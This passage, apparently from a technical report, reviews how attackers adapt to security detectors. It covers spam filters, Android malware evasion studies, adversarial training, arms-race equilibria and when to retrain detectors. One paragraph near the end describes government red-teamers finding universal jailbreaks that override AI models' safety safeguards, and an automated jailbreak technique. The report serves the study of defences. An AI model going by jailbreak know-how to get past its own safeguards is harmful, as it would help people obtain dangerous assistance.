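A company that always tests its current detector on current attacks sees a 95% detection rate every year and might conclude that nothing is changing. The top row is the decay curve of a frozen detector. The 2024 column shows how much the company gained by updating, since that year's attacks get past the oldest detector 38% of the time and the newest only 5%.

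In this example, newer attacks do better against every detector and newer detectors still catch the old attacks, which is the steady pattern of an arms race. If the last row were 72%, 83%, 90% and 95% instead, the newest detector would have lost some of its ability to catch the 2021 attacks, and attackers could benefit from reusing them. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, a sign of escalation on both sides is that each does best against the other's past versions and worst against its future ones.

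### Why the table needs a comparison group

The invented table could look the same if no attacker had noticed the detectors and criminals had switched to new tools or targets for other reasons. Decaestecker and colleagues faced a similar objection, because new strains might have kept arriving from other ponds, but they gave reasons to think this was unlikely. The objection is harder to dismiss for criminals, who have many more reasons to change than pond bacteria do.

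Most published decay curves come from detectors that researchers trained years after the attacks took place and never deployed, so the attackers can't have responded to those detectors.

To isolate attackers' response to a detector, an evaluator needs to compare attackers who faced it with similar attackers who didn't. Releasing the detector in stages can provide both groups. Suppose an email company turns on a new filter in region A in March and in region B in September. The company also silently runs a frozen copy of the filter on all the spam sent to both regions, including messages the live filter blocked. The figures are again invented.

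| Share of spam the frozen copy detects | February | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, filter released in March | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| Region B, filter released in September | 95% | 92% | 80% |

Between February and June, detection fell by 13 points in region A and 3 points in region B. If spam in both regions would otherwise have changed alike, the release accounts for the difference:

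(95 − 82) − (95 − 92) = 10 points

Between June and November, detection fell by 12 points in region B but only 4 in region A. Each fall followed a local release, so a new spamming tool that spread everywhere at once could not easily explain them.

The estimate will be too low if spammers who change their messages for region A also send the changed messages to region B. Separating groups of attackers is therefore as important as separating groups of customers. The company also needs to choose the release order without regard to recent attacks. If it protects the worst-hit region first, spam there may change simply because a large campaign ends.

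This design suits email, payments and social networks, where the operator sees every attempt. It is harder to use for malware, because an antivirus maker sees only part of what attackers produce, and attackers can buy the product and test against it anywhere.

### Two years of a cyber defence exercise

Locked Shields is an annual exercise in Estonia in which one team attacks computer networks and other teams defend them. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) used recorded traffic from the exercise to look for co-evolution between attackers and defenders. They trained classifiers to recognise traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers, then tested each one on traffic from the year it was trained on and from another year, which produced a small time-shift table.

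| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Malicious flows missed | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 98.5% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 96.8% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 97.1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 2018 | 2018 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Each classifier was most accurate on traffic from its own year, as one would expect if attackers and defenders were adapting to each other. The 2017 classifier was less accurate on 2018 traffic because it flagged twice as much benign traffic. It missed a smaller share of malicious traffic in 2018 than in 2017, so these figures are no evidence that attackers had become better at evading a 2017 model. Malicious traffic had changed somewhat too, since the 2018 classifier missed only 0.1% of it.

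Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the changes to co-evolution, because they don't know how either side's methods changed between the exercises. Their labels are also inexact, because they counted a flow as malicious only if it involved an outside computer known to belong to the attackers, which leaves out traffic relayed through infected machines inside the network. The organisers of such an exercise could run a much better test by recording both sides' methods and giving a new detector to only some of the defending teams.

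### Six spam filters and twelve years of spam

The closest thing to a full time-shift table from the field is for email. SpamAssassin is a free filter that adds up points from hand-written rules and usually blocks messages that reach 5. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six of its releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses set up only to collect spam. The researchers turned off rules that depended on outside blacklists because they couldn't reconstruct earlier versions of those lists.

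For each release, they counted how many of its new rules an average message matched. This number fell after the release date for five of the six releases. The exception was the last release, from June 2009, which had less than a year of later spam for testing. They also identified the release whose rules matched each message best. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

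They also measured how common individual signs of spam were before and after SpamAssassin began to look for them.

| Sign of spam | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
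| Sending computer has a dynamic address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Most techniques became rarer once a rule existed for them, but some spread. The study took its names for these outcomes, extinction and co-existence, from Pu and Webb, who in 2006 had tracked spam techniques over time with a single SpamAssassin release. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) formally defined the categories and repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages collected over five years. Tracking techniques with one release shows how often spammers use them but doesn't compare the filters of different years.

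Calais Guerra and colleagues see the declines as a sign that spammers notice when a filter detects their methods. That is plausible, and the study does measure a loss of detection rather than just a change in spam. But filter maintainers write rules for the tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its most popular is likely to become rarer with or without a rule against it. Several releases matched spam best in the year before they came out, so part of the decline may have started before spammers could have met the new rules.

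One of the study's examples has this problem. Pu and Webb found that at the end of 2003 spammers began to give up hiding words with HTML code, the formatting language of web pages. Pu and Webb credited filters for this, but SpamAssassin had no rules against the trick until its June 2004 release, so those rules can't have started the decline. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

Many spammers also seem not to have responded. When Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases detected them, 41% fell into a group that most releases caught easily, which included messages that openly advertised pills. This group still made up about a fifth of the spam at the end of the period. The researchers infer that spam comes from many separate senders, some of whom keep using old software. They also cite Sullivan (2004), who analysed 2,500 messages and found that a component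 that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information, while a changing one captured 16%.

A stronger study would compare the techniques that the filter added a rule against with equally popular ones it didn't target. If both declined at the same rate, the rules would have had little effect. The results also come from hand-written rules, which spammers could read because the filter's code was public. Spammers would find it harder to work out what a learned filter relies on.

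### How quickly attackers respond

Companies that run large services have watched attackers react to them directly. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook checked 25 billion actions a day for phishing, fake accounts and spam. They divide the contest into four phases:

1. **Attack:** the attack runs, and nobody has detected it yet.
2. **Detect:** the defenders know about it and are preparing a response.
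3. **Defense:** the response works, and the attackers haven't noticed.
4. **Mutate:** the attackers have noticed and are looking for a way around it.

The attackers' response time is the combined length of the last two phases. Stein and colleagues describe several such responses. When Facebook filtered phishing messages with predictable subject lines, the attackers inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images, and sent their messages through other channels. When Facebook began to check where users logged in from, the attackers disguised their location with proxies and networks of infected computers. The Koobface malware dealt with CAPTCHAs by showing them to the infected computer's owner, with a warning that the machine would shut down unless the owner solved them.

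These accounts are better evidence of adversarial drift than a decay curve is, because the defenders knew what they had deployed and saw what the attackers did next. But they give no dates for calculating how long attackers took to respond, and no figures for how much detection fell. The paper's one detailed timeline, of a phishing attack that Facebook detected in its eighth hour, measures the defenders' delay rather than the attackers'. The examples were also presumably chosen because the attackers had responded, so they can't show how often attackers give up or carry on unchanged.

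Facebook already had much of what a proper experiment would need. Its system could divide affected users into a regular group and a smaller holdout group, which did not receive the response. Stein and colleagues describe this as a way to check a classifier's decisions, such as whether people really rejected the friend requests it had labelled unwanted. To measure adaptation, the company would have to assign whole groups of attackers to one or the other, because an attacker with accounts in both would learn about the response.

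Facebook also blocked some phishing accounts secretly, so that the attacker still saw the messages but the intended victims didn't. An evaluator could compare these attackers with ones who were blocked openly. If the openly blocked attackers changed their messages sooner, it would likely be because they knew about the block. The system's logs would then give their response time in hours or days.

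Malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code could shorten the Mutate phase further, but a program that changes often doesn't necessarily become harder to detect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to collect successive versions of the program and score them with one frozen detector. They would also need a copy with rewriting turned off, because detection rates could fall for both copies if developers were also updating the program by hand.

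## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

Since archived malware can't show how attackers would respond to a new detector, an evaluator has to act as the attacker. The evaluator takes malicious samples that the detector catches, alters them, submits them again and counts how many get through.

### Setting the attacker's limits

The result depends on the attacker's limits as much as on the detector, so the evaluator should set those limits before the test and publish them with the result.

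The first limit is what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker can see inside the detector and read its exact scores. A "black-box" attacker submits a sample and may learn only whether the detector labels it malicious or benign. Black-box attackers often practise on a stand-in detector they have trained themselves. White-box tests suit a company checking its own product, because it has full access and wants to see the worst case.

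The evaluator also has to list the changes an attacker may make. An altered program must still do its harmful work, but unlike an altered photograph, which should still look the same to a person, it doesn't have to resemble the original. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* and concluded that the success of practical attacks depends largely on how freely the attacker can make changes.

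Finally, the evaluator sets a query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may submit each sample. Two figures then summarise the test:

attack success rate = samples that evade within the budget / samples detected before the attack

queries per success = all queries, including those spent on failures / samples that evade

Suppose an attacker starts with 200 detected samples and may submit each one up to 20 times. If 150 get through after an average of 4 queries and the other 50 fail after all 20, the success rate is 75%. The attack took 600 + 1,000 = 1,600 queries, or 10.7 per success. Reporting only the average of 4 would make the attack seem to need far fewer queries than it did.

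The success rate leaves out malware that the detector misses from the start. If the detector's recall is R and the attack success rate is A, the share of malware that it still stops is

R(1 − A)

A detector with 80% recall that loses 75% of its detections to an attacker stops only 20% of malware.

### Seven Android detectors

In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues published what they describe as the largest study of malware evasion so far. They attacked seven Android detectors, including Drebin, DeepDrebin and HCC. They built each detector with three feature sets, which ranged from 379 to 11,912 features. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022, then tried to get malware from the following year past them.

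The attackers saw only the detector's label and had 20 queries per sample. Each permitted change added harmless code from benign apps and left the malicious behaviour in place. The team trained its own attack program, REPLICANT, on a stand-in detector, where it learned by trial and error which changes to make and when to submit the result. The team averaged its results over 1,764 pairings of a stand-in and a target detector, which could differ in design, features and training year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

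| Attack | Success within 20 queries | Average queries per sample | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| APG | 65.2% | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Random changes | 59.4% | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 11.7 | 20.7 |

Random changes got 59.4% of the malware past the detector, about three quarters of the best attack's rate. Most of the danger therefore comes from the permitted changes themselves, and an attacker needs little skill to benefit from them. Skill mainly reduces the number of queries needed. REPLICANT used about half as many per success as random changes did.

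A detector can look robust because the evaluator chose a weak attack. DRMD, one of the seven detectors, lost only 25.2% of its detections to APG when the stand-in had the same design and features as the target. APG succeeded at least 64% of the time against each of the other six. An evaluator who used only APG would have judged DRMD by far the safest, but REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time.

Keeping a detector's features secret also offers limited protection against an attacker who adapts. Li and colleagues found that attackers who prepare samples on a stand-in need to know the target's features. McFadden and colleagues tested stand-ins that had the target's design but different features. Samples prepared in advance succeeded 42.5% of the time, but an attacker who could also submit samples to the target and respond to its labels succeeded 78.8% of the time. When the design, features and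 training year all differed, the adaptive attacker still succeeded 73.0% of the time.

These rates also depend on how the evaluator labelled the malware. When the team required four antivirus engines to flag an app instead of two, REPLICANT's success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to a larger test set and to better stand-ins, which approximated the target more accurately. The stricter rule therefore made the detectors look worse against REPLICANT, although it had made them look better on unaltered malware.

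### Evasion gets easier as a detector ages

REPLICANT's success rate rose to 89.4% on malware from two years after the detector's training and 95.4% on malware from three years after. The next table compares these rates with the success rate of random changes and with the share of malware that detectors missed when nobody attacked. That share is for detectors trained on 2021 apps. The last column shows R(1 − A), calculated from REPLICANT's results.

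| Malware from | REPLICANT's success | Success of random changes | Missed without an attack | Still stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year as training | 70.0% | 46.2% | 35.6% | 19% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% | 63.8% | 8% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% | 86.6% | 1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 0.2% |

Random changes, which take no skill, gained 29 points between the first and third years after training, while REPLICANT gained 17. This suggests that the detector got easier to evade, not that the attackers got better. The most likely explanation is that the malware an old detector still catches scores just above the detection threshold, so almost any change would push it below.

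If a frozen detector already misses 95% of malware without an attack, an attack can hide at most the remaining 5%. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the detector's age and its recall without an attack. The last column may overstate how well the detectors resist attack, because McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that every detector had caught. Malware that only some detectors caught was probably easier to get past them.

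### Fifteen rounds of adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters malware until it evades the detector, labels the altered samples as malicious and trains on them too. In mathematical terms, the defender looks for the model settings φ that solve

min over φ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a sample, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of versions that the permitted changes can produce. L measures the detector's error on the altered sample x′, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the version of each sample with the highest error, and the outer part adjusts the detector to minimize the average of those errors. The formula includes no protection against versions outside Δ(x).

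In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against the current detector, collected the samples that got through, and retrained the detector with them. They gave these attackers full access and no query limit and used only Drebin's features, so the results are not directly comparable with the 78.8% above. They repeated the process with APG as the training attacker. The table gives the average attack success rate against the seven detectors after retraining.

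| Attack used in training | REPLICANT's success | APG's success |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT, the stronger attack, protected the detectors from both REPLICANT and APG. Training against APG left them vulnerable, and both attacks still succeeded against one linear detector at least 99.9% of the time after 15 rounds. APG always picks the change that looks best at the moment, so it produces a narrow range of samples. REPLICANT explores as it learns, so the detector trains on many more variants of each app.

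The averages obscure HCC's clear failure against APG. After training against REPLICANT, HCC lost 18.2% of its detections to REPLICANT but 51.2% to APG. A company that tested HCC only against REPLICANT would have missed this.

Hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 on unaltered apps from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of testing, although over three years the average was slightly higher than without hardening. The first-month change varied widely between detectors. SecSVM, a linear model designed to resist evasion, lost 18 points, a random forest lost 1.5, and DeepDrebin gained slightly.

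The effort put into the attack also matters. With the same training effort in every round, REPLICANT almost stopped finding new ways through after five rounds. With the effort doubled every five rounds, it kept finding them through all 15. A defender who had stopped testing at round five could easily have concluded that the detector was secure, when the attack only needed more training.

### How long hardening lasts

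Real attackers can make changes that a defender did not train against. To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the permitted changes. They then attacked with the same half, adding another tenth of the full set at a time until the attacker could use every permitted change.

| Attack used in training | REPLICANT's success with half the changes | With all of them |
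|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Attackers' success against the better-hardened detectors rose by an average of 16.5 points for each added tenth. By the end, the better training gave an advantage of only about 5 points. The added changes were also broadly similar to those used in training, so a new kind of change could weaken the detectors more.

The experiment measures how long hardening lasts by counting new attack methods rather than months. Converting that count to months requires knowing how quickly attackers find methods the defender left out. If they found a tenth of the set every six months and their success rate rose evenly, it would go from about 9% to 42% in a year. The rate could also rise suddenly if attackers found something as new as image spam once was.

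A test on a commercial product gave a more encouraging result, though with similar limits. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) attacked a component of a well-known antivirus program. The component reads a report of what a Windows program did when run in an isolated test environment, such as which files it opened. The attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time at first and almost never after a few rounds of retraining.

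That near-zero rate applies only to the changes the attacker was allowed to make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let the attacker modify finished programs but not rewrite their source code, because they consider modifying finished programs the more realistic threat. That may be right for criminals who rent or buy malware, but someone who writes malware has the source code and can change much more. The researchers also warn that training against one attack can make a detector weaker against others. They advise defenders to work out the full range of changes that attackers can make in practice, and perhaps to train only on those.

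Li and colleagues similarly found in the earlier literature that effective defences often require the defender to know which changes the attacker can make, and that adversarial training is only as good as the defender's ability to identify the strongest attack. A hardened detector should therefore come with a list of the changes it was hardened against, and its owner should treat any new attack method seen in the field as a reason to test again.

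### Do repeated rounds settle?

If both sides keep responding to each other, the contest might approach a stable point where neither can improve, or it might go on indefinitely. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues gave researchers a way to study this by describing spam filtering as a game. The filter's owner loses something with every mistake, while the spammer gains from every message that gets through but loses something with every alteration. They calculated the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, and then the filter that does best against that response.

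Brückner and Scheffer later studied "prediction games", in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses how to alter the data. They found conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In another version, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the model before responding, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a product.

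An equilibrium can exist without the players ever reaching it by taking turns. Suppose a defender has two detectors and an attacker has two tricks, with these invented detection rates:

| | Trick 1 | Trick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 30% |
| Detector B | 40% | 80% |

Against detector A, the attacker uses trick 2, and detection falls to 30%. The defender switches to detector B and catches 80%. The attacker goes back to trick 1, detection falls to 40%, the defender returns to detector A, and the cycle starts again. If the defender instead picks detector A at random for 40% of messages and detector B for the rest, detection is 60% whichever trick the attacker uses:

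0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%

The attacker then gains nothing by switching. But a defender who always retrains against the latest attack would never find this mixture, and would report a detection rate of 80% or 90% if they measured just after each update.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a contest between an attacker and a network traffic classifier can settle quickly if the attacker is restricted enough. When their attacker looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, retraining the classifier once could stop most further attacks of that kind. They doubt that the defense would hold in practice, because attackers can choose from many communication programs and easily make drastic changes to their traffic. They speculate that defenders might end up blocking everything except a few narrow, changing patterns of approved traffic.

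### Evidence that the contest levels off

In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender of image classifiers learn. The attacker altered a picture until the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries per picture. The defence compared each query with earlier suspicious ones and gave a false answer if the query was too similar to them. The team tested two attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on small colour photographs and on handwritten digits. The table gives attack success rates for classifiers without adversarial training.

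| Who learned | BAGS, photographs | HSJA, photographs | HSJA, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Attacker, against a fixed defence | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Defender, against a fixed attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker, against the trained defence | 30% | 2% | 36% |
| Defender, against the trained attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both at once, attacker's best result | 5% | 23% | 36% |
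| Both at once, defender's best result | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The first two rows strongly support adaptive testing. A fixed defence that stopped at least 93% of fixed attacks failed against most attacks that had adapted to it.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that success swings back and forth as each side learns, then levels off at an equilibrium. The evidence for levelling off is thin, because the table contains only a few turns and whichever side learned last usually did well. The last two rows come from the same set-up, in which both sides learned together, but on the digits the attacker succeeded 36% of the time in one result and never in the other. If the contest had a single equilibrium, these figures ought to be closer.

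The defence may be useful outside image recognition, because it makes the attacker's queries less informative. An online malware scanner could give false answers to someone who submits many near-copies of the same file. It would have to avoid misleading software developers, who also submit many similar files.

### Twenty rounds without settling

*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) describes a longer simulation, in which two parties create a secret key by exchanging quantum signals. Anyone who intercepts the signals disturbs some of them, so the parties check the error rate and normally stop if it reaches about 11%. In the simulation, an eavesdropper learned when to intercept, while a detector learned which error rate, from 8% to 12%, should stop the exchange.

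In each round, Bagunu trained the detector against a fixed eavesdropper, then trained a new eavesdropper against the fixed detector. If the contest were settling, the detection rate would vary less in later rounds. Bagunu ran 20 rounds with three learning methods and different levels of background noise in the channel. The table gives the standard deviation of the detection rate in percentage points. For the last column, Bagunu trained five new eavesdroppers against one fixed detector.

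| Learning method and channel noise | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Five eavesdroppers, same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1% | 13.4 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Q-learning, 3% | 26.5 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| SARSA, 3% | 18.4 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Double Q-learning, 1% | 30.7 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Double Q-learning, 3% | 27.5 | 27.0 | 35.5 |

The swings did not shrink meaningfully, so the contest did not converge within 20 rounds. It is hard to say why, because the last column shows that training a new eavesdropper against the same detector changed the result about as much as a full round of the contest did. Much of the movement was therefore random variation in training and would have occurred without an opponent who adapted.

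At 3% noise, a good round for the detector tended to precede a worse one, which is some sign of a real back-and-forth. Bagunu could not distinguish this pattern from chance at 1% noise. Bagunu acknowledges that training the two sides in turns may have contributed to the instability, and that more capable learners might behave differently.

In the first row of the table, the detector caught the five eavesdroppers 23% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 38.6 points, so it must have caught one of them about nine times in ten and the others rarely. An evaluator who had trained only that eavesdropper would have called the detector excellent. It is safer to train several attackers and report the most successful one along with the spread in detection rates.

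At 5% noise, the learning detector caught between 90% and 94% of eavesdroppers, but a fixed 11% threshold had caught between 92% and 97% in Bagunu's earlier work. Eavesdropping was hard to hide from either detector because the noisy channel left so little room for extra errors. Without the fixed detector for comparison, one would have wrongly credited the high detection rate to learning.

Neither simulation answers the question for malware. The image contest was short, and the quantum contest was so noisy that a stable point would have been hard to see. Both also gave each side a fixed list of moves. McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that fixing the list matters more than the number of rounds, since 15 rounds of hardening helped little once the attacker's list had doubled.

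### What simulated attackers leave out

A simulated attacker tries every technique on its list but no others. McFadden and colleagues say their success rates apply to the changes and data they used and are not an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. A criminal might instead rewrite the malware, steal a trusted company's software certificate, or trick the user into turning the detector off.

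Other simplifications favour the attacker. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would affect an app's features, so their results depend on every altered app still working as intended. A commercial antivirus program also has several other ways to catch malware, so a file that gets past the learned detector may still be caught. Many real attackers also don't try very hard. Some spammers, for example, kept sending easily recognised messages for years.

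The number of queries a real attacker can make is especially hard to simulate. Someone who can test files or messages in private can make twenty queries with almost no effort or expense. For payment fraud, each query may be a real transaction with a stolen card, and the bank may block the card after the second attempt. The Android success rates are therefore a poor guide to fraud, and a bank would need a test with its own list of changes and a much lower query limit.

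An attack success rate is therefore a poor forecast of how many attacks will get through next year. It is more useful for comparing detectors tested under the same limits, or for checking whether an update has made a detector easier to evade.

### Human testers and language models

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by hiring people to attack a system and timing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this to test the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with dangerous requests. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported that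 the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. According to AISI, the increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request, and its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may now overstate the effort an attack takes.

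## Deciding when and how to retrain

Retraining can restore a detector's performance, but analysts have to label new samples, and engineers have to train, test and release the new model. The best retraining interval balances this work against the attacks that a newer model would have caught. Measuring how quickly the detector's performance decays gives a first estimate of that interval.

### The simplest schedule

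Suppose the monthly cost of a detector's errors grows by k with each month since its last training. If the owner retrains every T months, the extra cost climbs from 0 to kT and averages kT/2 per month. Each retraining costs C, or C/T per month. The total is

cost per month = C/T + kT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + k/2, is zero, which gives

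T = √(2C/k)

If a retraining takes 40 analyst hours and k is 5 hours, the best interval is √16, or 4 months. If k doubles to 10, the interval falls to about 2.8 months. The next table shows the total hours per month for other intervals when k is 5.

| Interval | Retraining | Extra errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 42.5 hours |
| 2 months | 20 hours | 5 hours | 25 hours |
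| 4 months | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 months | 5 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 hours | 30 hours | 33.3 hours |

Retraining twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, adds only 25% to the monthly hours, so a rough estimate of k is good enough. An owner who keeps retraining every four months when k is really 10 spends 30 hours a month, compared with 28.3 at the best interval.

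The value of k is the recall lost per month, read from the decay curve, multiplied by the number of malicious files per month and the hours of work each miss causes, plus the equivalent for any rise in false alarms. For example, the neural network tested on the BODMAS Windows files missed about 10% of malware in October 2019 and 29% eleven months later, an average loss of 1.7 percentage points a month. If a company receives 1,000 malicious files a month and spends half an hour on each one it misses, k is about 8.6 hours and the best retraining interval is three months. If each miss takes 50 hours, as a ransomware infection easily could, the best interval is nine days.

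Late labels add a cost that no schedule can remove. If the newest samples with usable labels are D months old, even a freshly trained detector is already D months out of date, and the total becomes

cost per month = C/T + k(D + T/2)

The best interval stays the same, but each month of delay adds k. In the four-month example, a delay of two months adds 10 hours a month, as much as retraining does. A bank that waits weeks for customers to dispute payments may therefore gain more from faster labels than from more frequent retraining. An email provider gets user reports much sooner.

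### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that performance declines steadily, but it rarely does. The BODMAS network did slightly better in June 2020 than in October 2019, and lost most of its performance in the last few months. An owner who had followed the three-month schedule would have retrained in winter and spring for little benefit.

For some detectors, the extra work caused by aging levels off. Suppose it grows by 5 hours a month for three months and then stays at 15 hours a month. An owner who never retrains spends 15 hours a month in the long run, while one who retrains every four months averages 19.4. Retraining this detector at any interval takes more time than leaving it alone, because each retraining takes more hours than it saves. The phishing detector trained on addresses from 2016 may have followed this pattern. But a plateau can end, as Drebin's did in late 2018,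 so the owner still has to keep measuring.

A new malware family can cause a sudden jump instead. If retraining happens every four months, a family that appears at a random time circulates for an average of two months before the next retraining. If the detector misses the family and this takes up 30 hours a month, waiting takes up 60 hours on average, while retraining immediately takes 40. As a rule of thumb, retraining early is worthwhile if the monthly loss multiplied by the number of months until the next planned retraining exceeds C.

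The formula also assumes that retraining doesn't affect k, which is wrong when attackers test each release. Suppose they need two days to get past each new version, after which the company loses 10 hours a day to their attacks. Each retraining takes 40 hours and prevents only 20 hours of losses. Releasing similar versions more often would increase the net loss, so the owner has to make each version harder to evade.

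### Forecasting whether a retraining will pay

Instead of assuming a straight line, an owner can forecast the errors of the current model and of possible replacements. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide the future into T steps and decide at each step whether to retrain. They look for the schedule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = eN × (αR + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

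N is the number of predictions per step and e is the cost of an error. R is the number of retrainings, and ε_t is the error rate of the model in use at step t. The ratio α = C/(eN) expresses C, the cost of a retraining, in units of error rate. With 1,000 files a month, half an hour per error and 40 hours per retraining, α is 0.08. A retraining then saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for four months, or by 8 points for one.

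The team also proved a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain:

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most the error rate on any step's data can change when the model's training data is one step newer. If the right-hand side is below 1, the owner shouldn't retrain during the period.

The limit is safe but loose. With α = 0.08, L = 0.01 and twelve monthly steps, it allows nine retrainings, while the interval formula gives one every four months, or two during the year after the first training. The limit rules out retraining only when a retraining takes more than 605 hours. Yet if errors grew steadily, a single retraining halfway through the year would save only about 180 hours of errors, so one that took 200 hours would not be worthwhile.

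To choose when to retrain, Regol and colleagues start with several past models and datasets and score each model on data from its own period and every later one, which fills the upper half of a time-shift table. They fit a simple linear model to these scores to predict a detector's error rate from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how much the data has changed. Because there are few scores to learn from, they forecast a range of error rates instead of a single value. They then estimate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and retrain if retraining has the lower 95th-percentile cost. They repeat the calculation at every step with the new results.

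They compared this method, called UPF, with drift alarms and with CARA, an earlier method that also considers cost. The next table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. ADWIN is a drift alarm that triggers retraining when it detects a statistical change in the data. The "perfect foresight" row shows the best schedule if all future error rates were known.

| Method | Retrainings when costly (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
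|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm ignores the cost of retraining, so it led to one retraining on average whether that cost was high or low. UPF came very close to the best schedule when the cost was high. When the cost was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as it should have, though it still beat the other methods.

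Regol and colleagues report that UPF consistently outperformed the alternatives on seven datasets, but in their figures it had the lowest average cost on only six. CARA was slightly better at predicting flight delays. None of the datasets contains malware. The closest to security is a set of Yelp reviews, some of them fake, on which UPF scored 0.1293 and CARA 0.1294, a negligible difference. UPF also relies on past data, so it might suit slow drift in software but can't predict a new malware family or an attacker's response to the next release.

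### Retraining when an alarm goes off

Drift alarms remain attractive because they can react to a sudden change without waiting for the next planned retraining date. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three alarms on Android malware. They took the five largest families in the KronoDroid dataset, 23,190 samples in all, sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50. They trained classifiers to tell one family from another, using 30 samples from each batch for training and 20 for testing.

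They compared three scenarios. In the static one, they trained a classifier on the first batch and never updated it. In the periodic one, they trained a new classifier on every batch. In the third, they retrained only when an alarm detected drift. The alarms worked as follows:

- The one-class SVM learns a boundary around the typical samples in a batch. It signals drift when the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount.
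- The clustering alarm groups the samples of two neighbouring batches and measures how well separated the groups are. A large change in this measure from one pair of batches to the next counts as drift.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

The table gives averages for a neural network over the 20 pairings of families, with a middling setting for each alarm.

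| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | 0 |
| Periodic | 96.7% | 100 |
| One-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | about 35 |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | about 42 |
| MMD alarm | 93.8% | about 31 |

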